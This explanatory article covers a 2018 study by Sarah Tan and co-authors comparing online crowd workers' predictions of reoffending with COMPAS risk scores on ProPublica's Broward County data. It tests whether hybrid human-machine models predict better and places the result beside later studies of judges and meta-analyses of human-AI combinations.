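# Sarah Tan and co-authors on combining human and machine predictions of reoffending

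## What did the study ask, and what data did it use?

In 2018 Sarah Tan, Julius Adebayo, Kori Inkpen and Ece Kamar compared predictions of reoffending made by untrained people working online with the scores of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use. They asked whether people and COMPAS make different mistakes, and whether a model that draws on both could predict better than either alone. The mistakes did differ, but not in a way that let the combined models predict significantly better on this data.

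Tan was then at Cornell University, where she took her PhD in statistics, and she spent summers working with Inkpen and Kamar at Microsoft Research. Salesforce's profile page *Sarah Tan* now lists her as Director of Responsible AI, with a visiting position at Cornell. Adebayo has since co-founded Guide Labs, which tries to build AI models that people can audit and steer from the start, as Adebayo (2024) explains in *Interpretable Intelligence*. The four posted their paper as a preprint in August 2018 and revised it that December.

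Tan and her co-authors reanalyzed data from two earlier projects and ran no survey of their own. The news organization ProPublica compiled a set of court and jail records in 2016, and two computer scientists at Dartmouth College ran an experiment on a sample of those records.

### COMPAS and the Broward County records

COMPAS is short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as equivant and keeps the formula private. According to Dartmouth's press statement *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the tool has assessed more than a million offenders since 1998. An assessment starts with a 137-item questionnaire, which defendants answer after their arrest. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on another risk tool, gives two of the questions: whether the defendant's parents ever went to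 jail or prison, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs.

The software turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, with separate scores for violent reoffending and for failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as "low", 5 to 7 as "medium" and 8 to 10 as "high". In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company equivant said that most of the items measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. It was objecting to the claim, common in news coverage, that COMPAS weighs 137 facts about a person to reach its score.

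ProPublica wanted to test COMPAS against what defendants went on to do. Its reporters picked Broward County, Florida, a large jurisdiction that uses the tool mainly to decide whom to release before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters used a records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, up to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found a matching error rate of 3.75%.

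A defendant counted as a reoffender if the records showed a new arrest within two years. Traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, and charges for crimes that came before the COMPAS assessment did not count. After the reporters removed people with less than two years of information, 7,214 defendants remained, of whom 3,251 had reoffended. Tan and her co-authors call this recorded outcome the ground truth and judge every prediction against it. It is only a proxy, because someone who commits a crime and never gets caught is recorded as a non-reoffender.

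ProPublica concluded from these records that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, which Northpointe disputed. The dispute made the data famous, and researchers have since tested their methods on it, mostly without looking closely at how ProPublica built it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake. Nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up by the time the records ended. ProPublica correctly left out the people in this group with no new arrest, but kept 998 who had been arrested again. Removing those 998 lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

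This problem matters less for a comparison of mistakes. The 998 people did have a new arrest within two years, so their outcomes are correct, but the file contains too many people like them. Barenstein found that correcting this hardly changes overall accuracy or the rate of each kind of error. It does change measures that depend on how common reoffending is, such as the share of people with high scores who go on to reoffend.

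### Dressel and Farid's experiment

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, published by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in January 2018, compared COMPAS with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. Dressel did the research for her undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, where Farid was a professor of computer science. They drew a random sample of 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's 7,214, chosen so that COMPAS made each kind of error about as often in the sample as in the full file. The sample also had the full file's surplus of reoffenders, and 47.6% of the people in it had reoffended.

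For the human side they went to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks online. Each worker read a short description of a defendant. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* lists the seven facts in it:

- sex
- age
- the criminal charge
- the degree of the charge (for example, felony or misdemeanor)
- the number of prior crimes as an adult
- the number of juvenile felonies
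- the number of juvenile misdemeanors

For example, a worker might read that the defendant was a 27-year-old man charged with felony theft, with two earlier convictions and a clean juvenile record. The workers also saw a brief explanation of the charge. They were then asked, "Do you think this person will commit another crime within 2 years?", and could answer only yes or no. Before seeing the next description, they learned whether they had been right and what their running accuracy was, as Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) describe in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. This feedback gave them a chance to learn as they went, which judges seldom get. Tan and others later put the same cases and question to language models in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024).

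Each worker judged 50 defendants, and 20 workers judged each defendant, so 400 workers gave 20,000 answers. Dressel and Farid then repeated the experiment with another 400 workers, who were also told each defendant's race. Tan and her co-authors therefore had 40 human judgments of every defendant, half from people who knew the defendant's race, to compare with a single COMPAS score.

To compare the workers with COMPAS, Dressel and Farid used the majority vote of the 20 workers and counted any COMPAS score of 5 or more as a yes prediction. COMPAS was right about 65.2% of the defendants. The pooled workers were right about 67.0% when they did not know the defendant's race and 66.5% when they did. The difference between 65.2% and 67.0% is 18 defendants in a thousand, which is not statistically significant. Pooling improved the workers' accuracy, since their individual answers were right only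 about 62% of the time.

Lin and colleagues found a similar tie when they repeated the experiment on this data, using the same kind of short descriptions and again giving feedback. People were 64% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and the number of prior convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS. Most of the useful information about these defendants seems to have been in those two numbers, which the workers also saw.

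Earlier research suggested that the machine would be more accurate. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, that compared clinicians' judgment with predictions from a formula or statistical rule. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, though in many of the studies the two did about equally well, and in a few the clinicians did clearly better. But Grove's clinicians were professionals, and here a crowd of strangers on the internet had matched a product that courts pay for. Farid called the result "troubling", and Dressel thought it cast doubt on the whole effort to predict recidivism.

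### Why equal accuracy left the question open

Tan and her co-authors asked which defendants the humans and the machine each got wrong. The accuracy figures don't show this.

Suppose there are ten defendants, numbered 1 to 10, and only the first five go on to reoffend. Predictors A and B are both wrong about defendants 1, 6 and 7 and right about the other seven. Each is 70% accurate, but consulting both is no better than consulting one, because they always give the same answer.

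If we replace B with predictor C, which is wrong about 2, 3 and 8, the accuracies stay the same, because C is also 70% accurate. But at least one of A and C is now right about each of the ten defendants, so anyone who could always tell which to trust would get all ten right. This is the hope behind complementarity, which means that two predictors err on different people in ways that let a combination beat either alone.

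The last part of that definition matters because A and C disagree about six defendants, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is right. Choosing between them by coin toss would get three of the six right on average. Adding the four on which A and C agree makes seven again. To do better, the combination needs some clue about which predictor to trust in each case. For example, A might be better with young defendants and C with people who have long records. Without such a pattern, combining two predictors may not improve accuracy, even if they make quite different mistakes.

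A and C also differ in which kind of error they make more often, which accuracy alone does not show. Tan and her co-authors also track four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who were predicted to reoffend. A makes this mistake with defendants 6 and 7, two of the five non-reoffenders, so its false positive rate is 40%. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who were predicted not to reoffend. A misses only defendant 1, so its false negative rate is 20%. C has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%. Before a trial, a false positive may keep someone in jail who would have been no danger, while a false negative may free someone who is soon arrested again. The other two rates are the false discovery rate, which is the share of yes predictions that are wrong, and the false omission rate, which is the share of no predictions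 that are wrong.

In ProPublica's full file, COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 1,282 of the 3,963 people who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 32.35%. It gave a low score to 1,216 of the 3,251 who reoffended, a false negative rate of 37.40%.

Both rates depend on where one draws the line between yes and no. If a score of 4 also counted as a yes, COMPAS would miss fewer reoffenders and wrongly flag more of everybody else. The study's main yardstick, the AUC (short for "area under the curve"), avoids the choice by looking at how well the scores rank people. Lin and colleagues define it as

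AUC = Pr( r(X₁) ≥ r(X₀) ),

where X₁ is a randomly chosen reoffender, X₀ a randomly chosen non-reoffender, and r the risk that the predictor assigns. Say two reoffenders have scores of 8 and 5, and three non-reoffenders have scores of 2, 4 and 6. That makes six pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. The reoffender has the higher score in five of them (the exception is the 5 against the 6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The formula counts a tie as a success, whereas the more common convention gives it half a point, and on a ten-point scale ties come up a lot.

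ProPublica quotes Northpointe's rule of thumb that an AUC of 0.70 or more is satisfactory and one between 0.60 and 0.70 is low to moderate. On a closely related measure, ProPublica found that the ten-point COMPAS score reached 66.4%, and Northpointe had reported 68% in its own study. AUC can also be calculated from the workers' votes, since a defendant with 17 yes votes out of 20 ranks above one with 6.

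Dressel and Farid's results had already suggested that people and COMPAS differed in which defendants they judged correctly. Dartmouth reported that the majority vote and COMPAS gave the same answer for 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. Two predictors with their accuracy would have agreed on only about 55% if their mistakes had been unrelated, so people and COMPAS tended to misjudge the same defendants. But they disagreed about the other 308, and one of them must have been right each time because the question was yes-or-no.

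## On which defendants do people and COMPAS go wrong?

A majority vote gives only a yes or a no for each defendant, while COMPAS gives a score. To compare the two more finely, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, turned the workers' votes into a score as well. Let h_ij be 1 if worker i predicted that defendant j would reoffend, and 0 if not. The Human score of defendant j is then

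h_j = (h_1j + h_2j + … + h_20j) / 2.

The Human score is a defendant's number of yes votes divided by two, so 17 yes votes make a score of 8.5. This is nearly the same scale as COMPAS, except that a defendant with no yes votes gets a 0, which COMPAS never gives. Dressel and Farid ran their experiment twice, so every defendant has a no-race Human score, from workers who did not know the defendant's race, and a with-race Human score, from workers who did.

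Agreement among the workers who judged the same defendant averaged 80%. The two Human scores came from separate groups of 400 people and had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. The two groups therefore gave these defendants almost the same scores. Those scores differed a good deal from COMPAS's, with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.53.

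Counting mistakes also requires a cut-off, the score at which a defendant counts as high risk. Tan and her co-authors tried every cut-off from 1 to 10 and chose 5 for both scores, because people and COMPAS had about the same accuracy and error rates there. Northpointe's medium-risk category also starts at 5. A Human score of 5 means that ten of 20 votes were yes, so a tied vote counts as high risk.

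### Why a vote share is not a probability

In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2018) used the same votes to show that the share of yes votes a defendant receives should not be read as the defendant's probability of reoffending. Bansak, a political scientist then at Stanford, was examining calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and the rates at which the event occurs. If the vote shares were well calibrated, about 85% of the defendants with 17 yes votes out of 20 would reoffend.

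Bansak sorted the defendants into ten bins by their share of yes votes and compared the shares in each bin with the actual reoffending rate. For comparison, he trained a logistic regression and a boosted-trees model, which adds up many small decision trees, on other defendants in ProPublica's file. Both models used the same seven facts that the workers saw. Over 1,000 tests, the models' probabilities stayed close to the real rates. The workers' results fell outside the boosted trees' 95% intervals in five or six of the ten bins, depending on how he modeled the uncertainty. Too many vote shares lay near 0% or 100%, and the reoffending rate didn't rise steadily from one bin to the next.

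Bansak also calculated the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a reoffender and 0 for anyone else. Lower is better, and a forecaster who said "50%" about everyone would get 0.25. The workers got 0.240, only slightly better, while the statistical models got between about 0.20 and 0.22. The workers' AUC was 0.709, within the models' range of roughly 0.69 to 0.76. The workers therefore ranked defendants fairly well but were far too sure about the ones they rated most and least likely to reoffend.

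The yes-or-no question probably explains much of this overconfidence. If all 20 workers think a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending, they will all answer yes, and the vote share will be 100%.

Bansak concedes that Dressel and Farid never presented the vote shares as probabilities. Tan and her co-authors mostly use the Human score to rank defendants or classify them as high or low risk, and calibration does not affect either use. But a Human score of 9 may not mean the same level of risk as a COMPAS score of 9.

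Bansak also points to the differences between workers. The least accurate was right 38% of the time and the most accurate 80%, which he takes as a warning against relying on any one person. But each worker judged only 50 defendants. If 400 workers all had a true accuracy of 62%, luck alone would spread their results from about 42% to 82%. The range he found is therefore weak evidence that some workers were much better than others.

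### Who was right about whom

With both scores reduced to high or low, each defendant falls into one of eight cases. The table shows how many of the 1,000 defendants are in each. Tan and colleagues report how many defendants only COMPAS got right and how many only the people got right. The approximate numbers for Cases 3 to 6 follow from those totals and from COMPAS's accuracy on the 476 reoffenders.

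| Case | COMPAS | People | Reoffended? | Who was right? | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Yes | Both | 245 |
| 2 | Low | Low | No | Both | 245 |
| 3 | High | Low | Yes | COMPAS | about 50 |
| 4 | Low | High | Yes | People | about 95 |
| 5 | High | Low | No | People | about 65 |
| 6 | Low | High | No | COMPAS | about 110 |
| 7 | High | High | No | Neither | 102 |
| 8 | Low | Low | Yes | Neither | 87 |

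People and COMPAS were both right about 490 defendants and both wrong about 189. Only COMPAS was right about 162, and only the people were right about 159, so when they disagreed, each was right almost exactly half the time. They were somewhat more accurate when they agreed, with 72% of those 679 predictions correct, compared with about 65% for either one across all defendants.

People and COMPAS also tended to make different kinds of error. Workers who did not know the defendant's race correctly identified 68% of the defendants who reoffended, compared with 62% for COMPAS. They correctly identified 64% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 69% for COMPAS. Workers who knew the defendant's race had nearly the same results overall, though the errors of both people and COMPAS varied with race.

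Part of this contrast comes from the rule for ties. Bansak reports an overall accuracy of 67.0% for the same votes, as Dressel and Farid did, so he probably counted a tie as a no. In his figures, the workers identified 66% of the reoffenders and were right about 68% of the non-reoffenders, only a point below COMPAS. The counts in the table, where a tie is a yes, imply about 71% and 59%. The workers missed fewer reoffenders than COMPAS under either rule, but a few dozen evenly split votes largely determine whether they also flagged many more non-reoffenders.

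Lin and colleagues also found evidence that people expect too much reoffending. They asked online participants to predict which defendants in Broward County would have a new arrest for violent crime. Only 11% did, and participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. Participants were 60% accurate without feedback and 83% accurate with it. COMPAS was 89% accurate, about the same as predicting that nobody reoffends. Expecting too much reoffending lowered accuracy much less in Dressel and Farid's sample, where nearly half of the defendants reoffended.

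### Imitating the two scores

Counting errors doesn't explain why people and COMPAS gave different answers, so Tan and her co-authors trained simple models to imitate each score, then looked at which facts about a defendant those models relied on. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) had developed this method in *Distill-and-Compare* to audit scoring systems with secret formulas.

The 2017 method needs data on people's scores, their real outcomes and some facts about them. The auditor trains one model to predict the score from the facts, minimizing the average squared difference between the real and predicted scores. The auditor then trains a second model of the same type to predict the real outcome from the same facts. If a fact affects the two models' predictions differently, the score may give it more or less weight than the outcomes justify.

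This only works if one can read the models. Tan and her co-authors used additive models, which have the form

prediction = h₀ + h₁(age) + h₂(prior convictions) + …

Each h is a curve showing how much one fact raises or lowers the prediction. The model can also include terms for pairs of facts. For each fact, the auditor can plot the score's curve and the outcome's curve together and subtract one from the other.

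The authors first tried the method on a case where they could check the answer. The Chicago police had published a risk score and named the eight facts that went into it. When the authors trained an imitation of the score on 16 facts, including eight that the police said they did not use, it gave almost no weight to those eight.

On the full COMPAS file, the curves for prior convictions nearly coincided, so COMPAS weighed a long record about as heavily as the outcomes warranted. The curves for age diverged at the extremes. The COMPAS imitation gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, although their actual risk appeared to be the highest of any age. It also rated women as riskier than their outcomes warranted. Only 3% of the people in the file were between 18 and 20 and only 19% were women, so the curves rest on less data for these groups.

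The models trained to imitate COMPAS were also not very accurate. Every type of model tried had a typical error of about 2 points on the ten-point scale, enough to turn a 4 into a 6. Adding 3,000 people to the training data barely reduced the error. A more likely cause was that COMPAS used information that ProPublica did not have.

Tan and colleagues devised a test for this in the 2017 paper. If a score depends on a useful fact missing from the file, the model of the score and the model of the outcome should both do badly on the same people, so their errors will be correlated. For COMPAS the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13, which is small but clearly above zero. For three other scoring systems it was zero or very close to it.

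In the 2018 study, the authors imitated COMPAS and the Human scores with additive models and short decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants by a series of questions, such as whether they have more than one prior conviction, starting with the question that separates them best. In every tree, for both people and COMPAS, the first question was about prior convictions. Age came next. People gave more weight than COMPAS to prior convictions and to whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanor.

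The imitation of the Human scores is more reliable, because we know exactly which facts the workers had. The 2018 paper assumes that COMPAS had the same facts, and so attributes any difference in the answers to different reasoning. Tan's earlier test makes that assumption doubtful. Some defendants may have received a high COMPAS score because of something in their questionnaire that the workers never saw.

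### Easy calls and shared mistakes

Tan and colleagues looked for what the 490 correctly judged defendants had in common, using a clustering method that groups similar people without a preset number of groups. It found two groups, which matched Cases 1 and 2 almost perfectly. The reoffenders in Case 1 had an average of 7.9 prior convictions and an average age of 30.3, compared with 0.34 and 40.6 for the non-reoffenders in Case 2. The groups were otherwise much alike. Tan and colleagues call these defendants "easy calls", since anyone who knew the number of prior convictions could have guessed whether most of them would reoffend.

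The 189 defendants whom both COMPAS and the people got wrong are harder to describe. Tan and co-authors call them "unknown unknowns", a term from earlier research for cases in which a model is highly confident and wrong. They treat agreement between COMPAS and the people as a sign of confidence.

In Case 8, people and COMPAS both wrongly predicted no new arrest. These 87 defendants had an average of 0.33 prior convictions, nearly the same as the average for the correctly judged defendants in Case 2. In Case 7, both wrongly predicted a new arrest. These 102 defendants tended to be under 25 and to have between two and five prior convictions. Many people in Cases 1 and 6 also fit that description, so based on age and prior convictions alone, a 23-year-old man with three prior convictions could belong to any of the three cases.

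COMPAS and the people agreed that 332 defendants were low risk, but 87 of them, or 26%, reoffended. Tan and co-authors suggest that both scores may rely too much on prior convictions, but these mistakes would also occur if both used the number of prior convictions sensibly. If nothing in the file distinguishes those 87 from the rest, the best prediction for each of the 332 is still that they won't reoffend, and a predictor would need more information to avoid the errors.

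### No clear pattern in the disagreements

The authors also trained a decision tree to predict which of the eight cases each defendant belonged to. They limited it to four levels of questions so that people could read it. A more complex boosted model performed within 10 percent of it, so the tree's simplicity is probably not the main reason it did not separate the groups clearly.

In Cases 3 and 5, COMPAS gave a high score and the people gave a low one. These defendants mostly had no prior convictions, which fits the finding that the people gave a defendant's record more weight. COMPAS was right in Case 3 and wrong in Case 5, and the main difference the tree found between them was the type of crime charged. That difference was unreliable, since some of the trees grouped the Case 5 defendants with Case 3.

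Case 6 is the largest group of disagreements. The people predicted that these defendants would reoffend, COMPAS predicted that they would not, and COMPAS was right. These defendants tended to be younger than 32.5 and to have between two and five prior convictions. In Case 4, the people and COMPAS made the same predictions as in Case 6, but the people were right. Many decision trees could not separate the two cases.

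In some trees, Case 4 had its own group, whose members tended to be older than 51.5 and to have more than six prior convictions. A long record would lead the workers to vote yes, while greater age may have lowered the COMPAS score. People may therefore predict better than COMPAS for older defendants with long records, but this group appeared too inconsistently across the trees to establish that.

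## Does combining people and COMPAS predict better?

The decision trees produced no clear rule for when to trust the people and when to trust COMPAS, but a statistical model might still detect a weak pattern. Tan and colleagues built three kinds of hybrid model that predict reoffending from both the COMPAS score and a Human score.

The simplest hybrid is a weighted average,

prediction = w₁ × (COMPAS score) + w₂ × (Human score),

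where the computer finds the weights that best predict who reoffended. The direct model also predicts reoffending, but it uses the facts about the defendant and the race, gender and age of the workers as well as the two scores. The indirect model tries to learn which score to trust. It trains only on defendants about whom COMPAS and the people disagree, predicts which of them is right, and then adopts that one's answer.

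The direct and indirect models are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random portion of the data. A single large tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data, and averaging many trees cancels some of these out.

Tan and her co-authors split the 1,000 defendants at random into 800 for training and 200 for testing, and repeated this ten times with new splits. They compared the hybrids with each score alone, with random forests that used facts about the defendant and at most one score, and with a random choice between the scores.

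### How much could a selector gain?

People and COMPAS were both right about 490 defendants and both wrong about 189. A model that chooses between their answers can therefore make a difference only to the other 321. If it chooses correctly for a share p of them, then

accuracy = (490 + 321p) / 1000.

A coin toss (p = 0.5) gives 65.1% accuracy, about what either achieves alone. Choosing correctly in 56% of disagreements gives 67.0%, which only matches the accuracy Dressel and Farid reported for the workers' majority vote. To reach 70%, the model would have to choose correctly in about 65% of disagreements. A perfect selector (p = 1) would reach 81.1%.

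Tan and colleagues call the perfect selector a "benevolent oracle", because perfect selection would require knowing the outcome in advance. They treat its AUC of 0.85 as the ceiling for any hybrid of the two scores. This ceiling holds for a model that only chooses between the scores. A direct model could in principle do better, because it also uses facts about the defendant and can predict the opposite when both scores agree, but in practice no hybrid came close to 0.85.

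### A small gain in ranking

The table gives the average AUC over the ten splits, for all defendants and for those about whom COMPAS and the people disagreed.

| Model | All defendants | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect selector | 0.85 ± 0.03 | – |
| Best hybrid | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.07 |
| Random pick, COMPAS or with-race Human score | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.54 ± 0.07 |
| No-race Human score | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.05 |
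| With-race Human score | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.04 |
| COMPAS score | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.49 ± 0.06 |
| Defendant's facts and no-race Human score | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.07 |
| Defendant's facts only | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.07 |

For all defendants, the weighted averages did best, with an AUC of 0.74. The direct models used more information but reached only 0.72 or 0.73. Picking at random between COMPAS and the with-race Human score got 0.73, which is higher than either score alone. Since a random pick uses no information about which score is more accurate, this is probably luck, and it suggests that differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little here.

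Still, averaging two scores should give a small gain when they are about equally good and their errors are only partly related, because some of the errors cancel. For two bell-shaped scores with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72 and a correlation of 0.52, the average should have an AUC of roughly 0.75. The observed 0.74 is consistent with a real benefit of about that size, though these data can't confirm it.

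The gain disappeared when the scores were converted to yes-or-no predictions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on reoffenders and non-reoffenders, was 0.65 for the weighted averages and 0.65 to 0.66 for the single scores. The weighted averages also had unstable error rates. The one that used the no-race Human score had a false positive rate of 0.41 ± 0.21, compared with 0.32 ± 0.03 for COMPAS. Tan and colleagues suggest that the hybrids may need a more carefully chosen cut-off.

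### The disagreements

Tan and colleagues then trained and tested the hybrids only on cases where people and COMPAS disagreed, since combining predictions could help most there. The paper gives inconsistent totals for these cases: 340 in the text, 321 implied by its counts for the eight cases, and 314 from adding its numbers for the three racial groups. The differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

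On the cases where COMPAS and people disagreed, the best hybrid was a direct model that used the defendant's facts, COMPAS and the no-race Human score. Its AUC was 0.60, but the same kind of model got 0.59 without COMPAS. COMPAS alone scored 0.49, no better than guessing. These cases exclude all the easy calls, and COMPAS and the people were each right on about half of them, so the low score does not mean COMPAS is useless in general.

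The number after the ± is the standard deviation across the ten splits, which measures how much the result depended on who was in the test set. Each test set had only about 65 disagreements, so luck alone would make an AUC near 0.60 vary by about 0.07, and a gain of 0.01 could easily be chance. Averaging over the ten splits reduces this variation less than ten independent samples would, because all ten reuse the same defendants.

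The authors argue that the differences between models may still be meaningful because the standard deviations are nearly the same for every model. But two equally good models would also have similar standard deviations. It would be more informative to compare two models on the same test set each time and see how consistently one predicts better. The authors interpreted these results more hopefully in the August version of the paper, but dropped that interpretation in December.

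### Four possible explanations

Tan and colleagues give four possible reasons for the small gains: errors in the recorded outcomes, the workers' lack of expertise, too little useful information about defendants (or the difficulty of predicting reoffending), and the small sample.

The outcomes are imperfect, since arrests are only a proxy for crime and may reflect racial bias. But random errors would shrink a real improvement without hiding it. If 10% of the outcomes were wrong at random, a predictor that was really 75% accurate would appear 70% accurate (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and one that was really 65% accurate would appear 62% accurate, so a true gap of ten points would shrink to eight.

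A larger sample would make it easier to tell a small gain from luck. The authors suggest repeating the experiment on all roughly 7,000 defendants in ProPublica's file. This might confirm a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 in AUC, and the random forests might improve with more training data. But the weighted average has only two weights to learn, so more data would probably not improve it much.

The shortage of information is a more convincing explanation. The workers knew only a few facts about each defendant, all of which are in the file. A model that had fully learned how those facts relate to reoffending would gain nothing from the workers' votes, since the votes are based on the same facts. The votes can help only if the workers' general knowledge makes up for what a model can't learn from 800 examples. COMPAS may add information from its questionnaire, but the workers had no comparable source.

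Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about the whole field in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*. They criticize experiments that use untrained workers for tasks requiring expertise, or that give people and the model the same information, because neither design gives much reason to expect the two together to do better than either alone. Dressel and Farid's experiment largely fits both descriptions, though they designed it to compare people with COMPAS, not to combine them.

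It is still unclear whether better information would help or whether reoffending is inherently hard to predict. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools and judges, cites a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. The best hybrid's AUC of 0.74 is slightly above that range. That could mean that reoffending can't be predicted much better than this, or only that all these tools use similar facts.

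### Did the experiment make people look too good?

Lin and colleagues tested how far Dressel and Farid's result depended on their design. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 participants on four data sets. Two came from Broward County, one covering new arrests of any kind and the other covering new arrests for violent crime. The other two used the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), another widely used risk tool. One covered 311 people under correctional supervision in a midwestern state, of whom 29% were arrested again. The other covered 1,954 people on probation in a southwestern state, of whom 9% went back to prison or jail. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to get feedback after each prediction.

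On Dressel and Farid's own data, participants were only slightly more accurate with feedback (64%) than without it (62%). Feedback made a much larger difference for violent crime, where new arrests were rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the workers' good performance in the original experiment "likely an artefact" of its design, specifically the feedback. But the small effect of feedback on the original data suggests that the balanced sample mattered more, since people who expected too much reoffending lost little accuracy on that sample.

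Lin and colleagues also varied how much information participants saw. For the LSI-R cases, some saw only age, gender and prior arrests, while others read about ten risk factors, such as employment and substance use. The longer descriptions hardly improved people's predictions, but they helped a statistical model rank defendants better. Among the probationers, the half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who were later locked up again, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' own model.

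More information therefore widened the gap between people and models. But the researchers gave people and the model the same extra facts, all relevant to risk, so the experiment does not test what people might add when they have information the model lacks.

Farid raised this objection in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*. He said that judges, prosecutors, parole boards and probation officers learn a lot about people over the years and use it in their decisions. On this view, feedback gave the online workers a small substitute for professional experience. John Monahan, a psychologist who has worked with one of Lin's co-authors, questioned how judges who face many possible risk factors and get no feedback could match a statistical tool.

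Extra information can also make judgments worse. Tan and colleagues point out that in the studies Grove reviewed, clinicians did worse relative to the formula when they had interviewed the person. The researchers therefore asked for data on when real judges and tools agree or disagree, and on what else the judges knew.

### What happens with real judges

Such data are harder to analyze than the workers' votes. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data come from the decision process researchers want to improve. Judges also weigh things besides risk, so a decision to jail someone is not simply a prediction.

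*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so the better group was about six people.

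Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also found that the better judges were less likely than the others to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one did little to predict misconduct. Some people can therefore add useful information to a risk score, but they are a minority, and a court would have to identify them.

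Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reported a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly assigned whether the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. The assessment uses nine facts about a defendant, including age and criminal history, to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. The results are from interim data.

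Randomization partly solves the missing-outcome problem. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without a deposit. If the judge releases fewer of these people without a deposit in one group, the judge must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on correspondingly more of them. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in errors between the groups, even though they can't observe the total number of errors in either.

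The judge disagreed with the tool in 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in about 25% after seeing it. But the recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended unnecessary cash bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for the best way to combine the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, using new criminal activity as the outcome. The best rule was to show the judge the recommendation only in a few extreme cases, with high risk scores and a warning of violence. This lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation. A rule for when to follow the tool outright gained even less, 0.4 points in the worst case. Like Tan's hybrids, the combination improved very little on the better of the two alone.

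The algorithm did better than most judges' overrides in the first study, but the judge did better than the tool in the second. The results probably depend on the tool, the court and the judge. A recommendation can also change decisions without making them more accurate. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

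### When do combinations beat the better partner?

Research in other fields shows a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

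The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when the people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that, on average, the combinations lost accuracy on decision tasks, which include predicting reoffending, and gained on creating content.

Newer systems have not changed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found in October 2026 that combinations of people and machines did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from 171 comparisons, whose results varied widely.

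In most of these experiments, people saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, so they could ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Tan and colleagues avoided that problem by combining two independent predictions with a formula. The losses in the meta-analyses therefore do not show that statistical combinations fail, and Tan's weighted average ranked defendants no worse than the single scores did.

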